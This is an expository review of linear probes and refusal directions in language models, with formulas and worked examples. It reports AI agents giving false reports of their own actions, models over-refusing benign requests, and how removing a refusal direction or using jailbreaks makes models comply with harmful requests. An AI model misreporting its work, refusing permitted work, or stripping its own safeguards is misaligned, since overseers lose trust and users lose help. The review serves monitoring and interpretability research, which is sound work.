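# Linear representations of behavioural traits in language models, and which traits probes can detect

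## What it means for a trait to be a direction, and how a probe reads it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which carry information about much more than the next word. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to detect behavioural traits, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request, whether it is deceiving someone, or how sure it is of an answer. Researchers can learn something from a working probe about how the model stores a concept. Probes are also practical for monitoring because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they need six orders of magnitude less computation than monitoring with a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes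 probes that Google already uses against misuse in its Gemini models.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear probes work often enough that many researchers believe models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. But calling a trait like deception a direction can mean several things, and a successful probe establishes only the weakest of these claims.

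### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from a token's vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that output to the vector. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, writes this step as y = x + z, where x is the old vector, z is the layer's output, and y is the new vector. The vector that every layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. An activation, written h below, is the vector for one token at one layer.

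A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space as the model's activations. The weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … gives the score of an activation h along w (the projection of h onto w, if w has length 1). Directions might matter because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If an early layer adds a multiple of w, a later layer can recover that multiple with a weighted sum.

### The hypothesis, stated two ways

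*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the best-known formal version of the hypothesis. Its theorems connect three senses in which people had used "linear": words that differ only in some concept differ along a common line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

In their set-up the model maps a context x to a vector λ(x) and each possible next word y to a vector γ(y), with

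P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Take a two-valued concept such as male/female and the word pairs that differ only in it, like king/queen and man/woman. The concept has a linear representation among the output words if there is one vector g such that, for essentially every pair, the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple of g. Measurement follows in one line. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

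log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·g, with α > 0.

So g serves as the weights of a linear probe. The scale α may vary from pair to pair; the direction does not.

Changing the concept takes a second vector, l, in the space of context representations. Park and colleagues compare pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that differ in the odds of the target concept but not in the odds of any concept that can vary independently of it, such as whether the text is French. If the differences between the representations in all such pairs are positive multiples of l, then adding more of l to a context's representation makes the female word steadily more likely without changing the odds of French.

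The vectors g and l generally differ. They coincide only under a special way of measuring lengths and angles, which Park and colleagues estimate from the covariance of the word vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probe weights and steering vectors are both arrays of d numbers in code, but respond differently to a change of coordinates. Under h → Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw. The best direction for reading a trait is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

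Less of this carries over to behavioural traits than the frequent citations suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs cover only the model's last layer. The experiments it reviews usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The construction also depends on matched word pairs, which are hard to find for a trait like deception because a word such as "king" has no deceptive counterpart.

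Chris Olah of Anthropic offered a looser statement that does not depend on word pairs, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). On this account a representation is linear if it has two properties:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger or more certain feature contributes a longer vector pointing the same way.

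John Hewitt challenged both properties experimentally in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Neither property requires a feature to have only one dimension. Olah deliberately separates these properties from one-dimensionality, having conceded that an earlier definition conflated them. The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the day of the week. A probe for "Tuesday" can still work well, because Tuesday sits at a fixed angle on the circle.

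A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the trait. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white were 62–75% accurate. On the same model, probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it means that "deception is linear" can't be tested without those four details.

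### Three claims and their tests

Someone who reports a "deception direction" may be claiming any of the following:

1. The trait is linearly readable. Some weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts it.
2. The trait occupies one direction. A single vector carries it, and little trace of the trait remains elsewhere.
3. The direction is causal. The model's later computation uses it, so altering it alters behaviour.

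Testing whether a probe can read a trait requires examples that the probe was not trained on. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the trait is readable. Held-out examples from the same dataset are a reasonable minimum. A harder test is transfer, which uses a dataset built in a different way.

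To test whether a trait occupies one direction, researchers find the direction, remove it from every activation, and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe does no better than chance, the first direction held everything a linear probe could use. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeated this cycle on probes for deceptive arguments and found from 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in two larger models. This is strong evidence against a single deception direction in their data, but deception itself may not need that many. Deceptive and honest arguments also differ in wording and tone, and each difference can add a direction. Removing a slightly misestimated direction also leaves a remainder for the next probe to find. If a trait does need several directions, it is better described by a subspace, the set of all their combinations.

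Causality calls for intervention. Write r for the direction scaled to length 1. Two operations are standard:

- Removal: replace h with h − (r·h)r, which sets the score along r to zero. If the behaviour disappears, the direction was necessary for it.
- Addition: replace h with h + αr on inputs where the behaviour would not normally occur. If it appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it. Adding a direction in this way is called steering.

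Either result can mislead. Removing r may change nothing even though the model was using it, because the model may hold a second copy of the information. Adding r with a large enough α can push activations outside the range the model produces by itself, and odd behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size and check that the model still writes sensible text. The two operations also involve slightly different objects. Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues, in their study of refusal, added a vector whose length affected the outcome, then removed a component defined only by the line along which the vector lies, and counted both as evidence for one refusal direction.

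The first two claims do not imply the third. An activation can contain readable information that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between the formation of a representation and its use, and probing alone provides evidence only of formation.

### Two ways to find a direction

The difference-in-means probe subtracts one average from another:

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the mean activation over examples with the trait and μ₋ the mean over examples without it. The probe flags an activation when w·h exceeds a threshold. There is nothing to fit except the threshold.

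Logistic regression learns the weights instead. It models the probability of the trait as

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and picks w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for examples with the trait and 0 for the rest. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. Because logistic regression can exploit any entry that helps tell the classes apart, it often predicts better on data like its training data. The same freedom lets it exploit accidents of that data. The difference in means is cruder, but it is a displacement between two places in activation space, which makes it a natural candidate for steering.

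Before using either formula, a researcher has to pick a layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in a Llama model using cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. Middle layers are a sensible default, but they aren't always best. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probed a Mistral model for lies at 20% and 66% of its depth. The deeper layer gave better results on one dataset and much worse results on another. Choosing the layer on the test data would overstate any probe's performance, because the best score from eighty layers is partly luck.

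Then there is the matter of tokens. A response of 300 tokens has 300 activations at each layer, and the monitor needs one verdict. The plainest solution averages the token scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ.

Other probes use only the last token, the highest-scoring token, or a weighted average with learned weights (an "attention" probe, which is no longer strictly linear in the activations). The best choice depends on where in the text the evidence appears. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect whether a conversation had high stakes, which often depends on the whole exchange. They found that averaging worked well and using only the last token worked badly. Averaging is weak when a very long document contains only a few incriminating words. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and built versions that keep the strongest token scores so that harmless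 text doesn't dilute them.

### Scoring a probe

A probe outputs a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. Kramár and colleagues chose it on a validation set by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. They drew the validation data from a different distribution than the test data so that the threshold would not be tuned to the test conditions.

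Accuracy is a poor summary when the trait is rare. If 1% of responses are deceptive, a detector that never flags any is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the probe's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, so the same detector scores 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. A probe with an AUROC of 1.0 can still fail in practice. For example, if every score on a new dataset rises by ten, the ranking stays the same, but the old threshold may flag every example.

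For monitoring, the share of positives caught at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of negatives wrongly flagged) is more informative than AUROC, and it can be low even when AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks with software tools, labelled the runs in which an agent's report contradicted what it had done, and trained a probe to detect these false reports. For runs by Gemini models, they replayed the transcripts through a different model and probed that model's activations. AUROC on these runs was 0.979, but the probe caught only 7 of the 37 false reports at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The exact shares are uncertain with so few positives, but the pattern is not unusual. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but caught 43% of high-stakes cases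 at a 1% false-positive rate on test data. The best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the 1% false-alarm rate per turn, and their agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, that rate would flag about 15% of innocent runs of that length.

### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries. In dataset A, the examples with the trait are (4,1) and (6,3), and those without it are (0,3) and (2,1). The class means are (5,2) and (1,2), so the difference in means is (4,0). A probe that uses this difference as its direction gives the second entry no weight, and its score divided by 4 is the first entry. A threshold of 3 on that entry separates the classes perfectly.

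In dataset B, the points (1,5) and (1,7) have the trait, and (1,1) and (1,−1) do not. The probe from dataset A gives all four points a score of 1.

| Dataset | Trait | Activation | Score, probe from A | Score, probe from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (4,1) | 4 | 11 |
| A | yes | (6,3) | 6 | 21 |
| A | no | (0,3) | 0 | 9 |
| A | no | (2,1) | 2 | 7 |
| B | yes | (1,5) | 1 | 17 |
| B | yes | (1,7) | 1 | 23 |
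| B | no | (1,1) | 1 | 5 |
| B | no | (1,−1) | 1 | −1 |

On B, the probe gives every example the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. No score exceeds the threshold, so balanced accuracy is also 0.5. Yet a threshold of 3 on the second coordinate would separate the classes in B perfectly. Failed transfer shows that this probe did not detect the trait, but the activations may still represent it linearly.

Training on both datasets at once gives a probe that can read the trait in both. The pooled difference in means is (2,3), and its scores, in the last column, separate all eight points at a threshold of 10. However, the trait does not occupy a single direction, because after (2,3) is removed from every activation, each dataset still separates perfectly along the remaining line, through (3,−2), with the trait at the high end in A and at the low end in B.

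Real probes fail in a similar way. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on one collection of truthful and deceptive responses and tested them on four datasets of other lies, where their mean AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the within-dataset probes used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Still, probes could clearly distinguish most of the lies from truthful responses using some of the model's activations.

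### Success for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. If the deceptive examples come from prompts that instruct the model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the deception. Deceptive answers may also be longer, more formal, or concentrated on certain topics. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely on maleness too. It would still score well on any test set with the same imbalance.

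When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages to use as training data, the results relied on telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial". They changed the generation procedure, then used a classifier based only on which words occur to remove examples that such words made easy to classify. The same check is useful on any trait dataset, because a probe's success is weak evidence about the model's internal state if word counts alone can separate the two classes.

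A probe may also learn the task by itself, whatever the model represents. In the essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to photography. A network can learn to label a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No model could have learned those tags from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

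| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. The linear probe and the neural network are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. This is a major reason to use linear probes, although their 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows that they memorise a good deal too.

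A control task does not detect a confound in the data. Its random labels are unrelated to both topic and trait, so a probe that relies entirely on topic can still show high selectivity. Detecting the confound requires examples in which the trait varies but the topic stays the same, such as honest and deceptive answers to the same question, of similar length and in the same style.

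## Refusal of requests

Chat models decline some requests, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers create this behaviour by training models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusal is convenient to study because a list of stock phrases catches most cases. It is also the trait with the strongest early evidence for a single direction, and later papers have tested the extent to which that evidence holds.

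### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from four safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format places between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

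The difference in means between the two sets gave one candidate vector for each layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 64 further instructions and kept the one that changed refusal the most while changing other behaviour the least. They did not use accuracy as a probe to choose the vector.

They then ran the necessity and sufficiency tests from the previous section. On 100 new harmful instructions, the unaltered models refused nearly every time. With the direction removed, the models refused less often, and a separate classifier labelled many of their answers unsafe. The classifier was needed because a model writing nonsense would also stop using refusal phrases. Adding the direction on 100 harmless instructions increased refusals. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because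 yoga might be dangerous.

The same pattern across 13 models is broad evidence that the direction is causal. It is weaker evidence that refusal occupies only one direction, since other directions might also control it. Arditi and colleagues described their result as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract such directions. They also warned that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their comparison of harmful and harmless requests could not settle this, because the models refused almost all of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones.

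Unlike the work above, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) measured how well a probe detects refusal. It used a difference in means at each layer and tested on held-out prompts from 108 matched sets. The AUROC for detecting refusal first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996–0.998 in layers 50–55. Activations for the study's three prompt forms were already separable at layer 1, long before refusal could be detected this accurately, so separation between prompt forms alone is not evidence of refusal.

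Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is not linear. They compressed the activations of six small models into a few dimensions using principal component analysis, which is linear, and two nonlinear methods. Harmful and harmless prompts formed tighter clusters under the nonlinear methods. But principal component analysis keeps the axes along which activations vary most, even if they are unrelated to harm. A linear probe might separate the same prompts perfectly along an axis that the analysis discarded. The study also included no interventions, so it provides only weak evidence about Arditi and colleagues' claim.

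### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful instructions lying closer to refused harmful ones. At the last template token, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, with accepted harmful instructions lying closer to accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless instructions fitted the same pattern at both positions.

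This gives two directions, one for harmfulness at the earlier token and one for refusal at the later token. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between them in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Since Arditi and colleagues also extracted their vectors at template tokens, their direction is probably closer to the refusal direction than to the harmfulness direction, despite how they chose their prompts.

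Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which the two directions should lead the model to different answers. They described a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
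|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change in the model's judgement of harm would, while the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

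The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the work objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name, and that the direction may act rather shallowly by eliciting refusal words. But if it pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, the answer can't show whether the model's underlying judgement changed. The bomb example does show that the refusal direction is not simply a second harmfulness direction, because a harmfulness direction should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

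The distinction matters for monitoring because a probe for refusal will miss jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusal training, when they succeed and the model is not about to refuse. A probe for harmfulness may still catch them. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies nearer the harmful or the harmless cluster. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against a Qwen2 model, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

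Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a harmfulness probe may need broader training data than a refusal probe. They also found that some jailbreaks mainly suppress refusal, whereas *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the reply begins. *HARC* presents a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

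### Cones of directions

Even if one direction can control refusal, others might do so equally well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They defined a refusal direction as one that makes refusal steadily more likely as more of it is added, and whose removal stops refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

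They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cone they generate is the set of all non-zero sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of another. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cones so that every direction inside them would meet both requirements, and checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone.

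Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and in the smallest Gemma model performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models appeared to support higher-dimensional cones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models' activations have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

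It is tempting to treat directions at right angles as separate mechanisms. For a single layer the algebra supports this. If r·v = 0 and v has length 1, removing v from an activation h leaves the score along r unchanged:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h.

But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation and may write a different amount of r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

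Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several independent refusal directions, although those found later had less effect than those found earlier. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, but each additional direction added less. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

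That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of three activation entries exceeds 5. A harmful request produces (2,2,2), and a harmless one produces (0,0,0). The decision depends on a single score, the projection onto (1,1,1). Yet adding 6 to any one entry of the harmless activation causes a refusal, and setting any one entry of the harmful activation to zero prevents a refusal by lowering the sum to 4. Every non-negative combination of the three axes passes the same two tests, so this model has a three-dimensional refusal cone. Removing one axis doesn't change the scores along the other two, and removing two axes lowers the sum more than removing one.

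So several separate inputs to one decision could produce much of what Wollschläger and colleagues saw. Their training procedure also makes distinct mechanisms hard to establish. They optimised each direction to reproduce refusals and answers generated by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be.

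There is some evidence that the extra directions are more than artefacts of optimisation. Certain changes to a prompt's text sharply reduced the presence of one independent direction in the activations, and the model then refused less often. Input text alone can therefore change the activations along that direction, though this doesn't show how much the model relies on it for ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

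Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. A request may be too vague to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took eleven categories of refusal from four datasets and computed a difference in means for each, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

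In Gemma, the cosines between the eleven directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues stress how different the directions are, but a cosine of 0.5 also shows a lot of overlap, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

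Some of that overlap may come from the method. Ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of benign prompts, so anything unusual about that pool will appear in all ten.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction and counted refusals on 200 test prompts, half of which deserved a refusal. They selected the prompts so that the unaltered model refused 50 of the 100 prompts in each half. In the table, the first figure is the refusal rate on prompts that deserved a refusal, and the second is the rate on benign prompts, known as over-refusal.

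| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Unsupported request | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete request | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Turning up almost any of the directions raised both refusal rates together, which Joad and colleagues describe as a single control knob. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, while the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

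These figures are less decisive than they look, because most come from steering so strong that the model refused nearly everything. Any two directions will have the same trade-off once both rates are near 100%. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker settings and report the same overall pattern, though the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually. The table also shows a clear exception in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the overall refusal rate.

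A shared component would explain why different directions have similar effects. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a part specific to its category, and that all these parts have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the middle of the observed range. Adding either one would also move the activation equally far along the common part.

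Joad and colleagues looked for this structure with sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features that recurred across the categories and a larger set specific to one or a few categories. Steering with the top ten features for a category also raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

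The results of removing directions are less consistent than the steering results and deserve less weight. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions reversed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, whereas removing a direction computed from all the categories together reversed 81%. This is consistent with a shared component that each single category estimates poorly. But Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on the safety datasets and left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on the non-safety ones. This is hard to reconcile with the mixed-set result, where removing the same direction reversed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

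Other comparisons find partial overlap. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that refusals caused by lack of knowledge share a large component with safety refusals, with a peak cosine of 0.70–0.79 across six models. Over-refusals seem to overlap less with safety refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied refusals of harmless tasks with alarming content, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the over-refusal direction varied with the task. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests suppressed those refusals more than over-refusals.

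Maskey and colleagues also argue that over-refusal spans more dimensions, because its activations need more principal components to account for 80% of their variance. But the over-refusals came from several tasks, and the task influenced the activations much more than refusal did. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore reflect tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis rather than over-refusal. Their probes may also have detected something other than the type of refusal, because a classifier could distinguish over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to possible differences in wording between the source datasets.

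### How many dimensions control requires

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, defined a quantity for how many directions someone would need to control refusal, which cosines cannot show. They measure two success rates for a subspace of k dimensions. S_add(k) is the share of responses that show the behaviour after steering within the subspace, and S_abl(k) is the share that no longer show it after the subspace is removed. Incoherent responses count as failures in both.

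The steering dimensionality is the smallest t that meets two conditions. Up to t, extra dimensions should not make either form of control worse:

S_add(k+1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k+1) ≥ S_abl(k), for k < t.

Beyond t, they should make little difference:

S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t), for k ≥ t.

Under this definition, a behaviour with several effective directions is still one-dimensional if each direction works alone and combining them adds nothing.

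Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. One dimension was enough to control refusal reliably in both models. Three ways of constructing the subspace worked in Qwen, and two of them worked in Llama.

To study refusals in general contexts, Wang and colleagues generated a refusing and a compliant response to each of a set of harmless questions, then computed a subspace from the differences. At test time, they instructed the model to refuse every request. Even five dimensions were not enough. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and removing the subspace remained ineffective. In Qwen, removing it affected refusal but also made the responses less coherent. The subspace for safety refusals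 had little effect on these general refusals.

The two experiments differ in where the activations were taken as well as in the reason for refusing. Wang and colleagues took the safety activations at the end of the prompt, before any reply, and the general ones at the end of a finished response, after the model had already refused. A subspace from that later position might capture features of the refusal text and miss what caused the refusal.

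The general test is also demanding, because the intervention must override an explicit instruction to refuse everything. It's debatable whether refusing on instruction is the same trait as declining a dangerous request. The five-dimensional subspaces that Wang and colleagues constructed were insufficient, but another five-dimensional subspace, perhaps one found by direct optimisation, might work.

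### Where the geometry comes from

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that refusals of very different requests might share one direction because they begin with the same words. The paper is a case study of OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose developers also released its intermediate training stages.

The argument starts with the first word of a refusal. Training lowers the loss −log P(r), where r is the first token of the desired reply. At the last layer, the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation is

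g = −w_r + Σ_y P(y) w_y,

where w_y is the vector that the model uses to score token y as the next token. Training tends to move activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", every harmful prompt receives a push towards the same vector. With varied openings, the pushes point in different directions.

Labunets measures how concentrated such a set of vectors is by its stable rank. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the squared length that lies along the single best-fitting direction. It equals 1 if all the rows lie on one line, and n if they spread evenly over n perpendicular directions. For the training targets alone, each represented by a vector with a 1 at the correct first token and 0 elsewhere, the formula is simple:

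stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common first token).

If all refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If they are evenly divided among 16 tokens, it is 16.

Labunets took the finished model's activations on 60 harmful prompts and subtracted its average activation on harmless ones. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, meaning they were concentrated in a few directions. A further step of refusal training would cause similarly concentrated changes, whose main axis had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction at layer 7. The axis is related to the refusal direction but leaves much of it unexplained.

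A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence. Labunets paired 40 chemistry questions with refusals that opened with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then reduced refusal by less. The questions were the same in every version, so varied subject matter can't explain the difference. The experiment used only one small model, and Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

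Model checkpoints released from different training stages help show when the refusal direction forms. The base model, which had no assistant training, rarely refused requests, and removing its harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, the model had a working refusal direction. Removing the direction had a larger effect after later stages, although the direction changed little.

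*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post, reports that directions taken from the model late in pretraining can modestly steer the finished assistant, and that directions from any later stage do so much more effectively. Perhaps the model already learns to separate harmful from harmless text during pretraining, and assistant training connects that distinction to refusal.

### Whether the findings conflict

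Many of these findings are compatible because they concern different properties. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction could control safety refusals, which does not require that direction to be unique. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that other directions could control them too. Wang and colleagues found models in which one dimension was enough and could be chosen in more than one way. The different directions that Joad and colleagues found are also compatible with these results if each contains enough of a common component.

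Adding a vector is also an easier test to pass than removing one. Any vector that points partly towards refusal can cause refusals if it is long enough, but removing a vector won't prevent them if the model has another way to produce them. This may be why the papers agree more about inducing refusals than about preventing them.

Findings conflict on whether one direction is always enough, even for safety refusals. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that a single direction did not suffice in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. Size alone can't explain this, since Arditi and colleagues found an effective direction in models of 70 billion parameters and more. The Qwen 3 models are newer and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and either their training or that reasoning could matter. If Labunets is right that training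 data shapes the geometry, models with different refusal training may well need different numbers of directions.

Non-safety refusals are the other unsettled case. Joad and colleagues found one mixed direction whose removal reversed 70–87% of refusals across their eleven categories, depending on the model, while Wang and colleagues could not reliably control general refusals with five dimensions. Most likely, refusal works differently when a model is ordered to refuse everything than when it declines without such an order. Applying Wang and colleagues' test to the eleven categories would help settle this, provided that the activations all came from the same point before the reply.

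## Whether a statement is true

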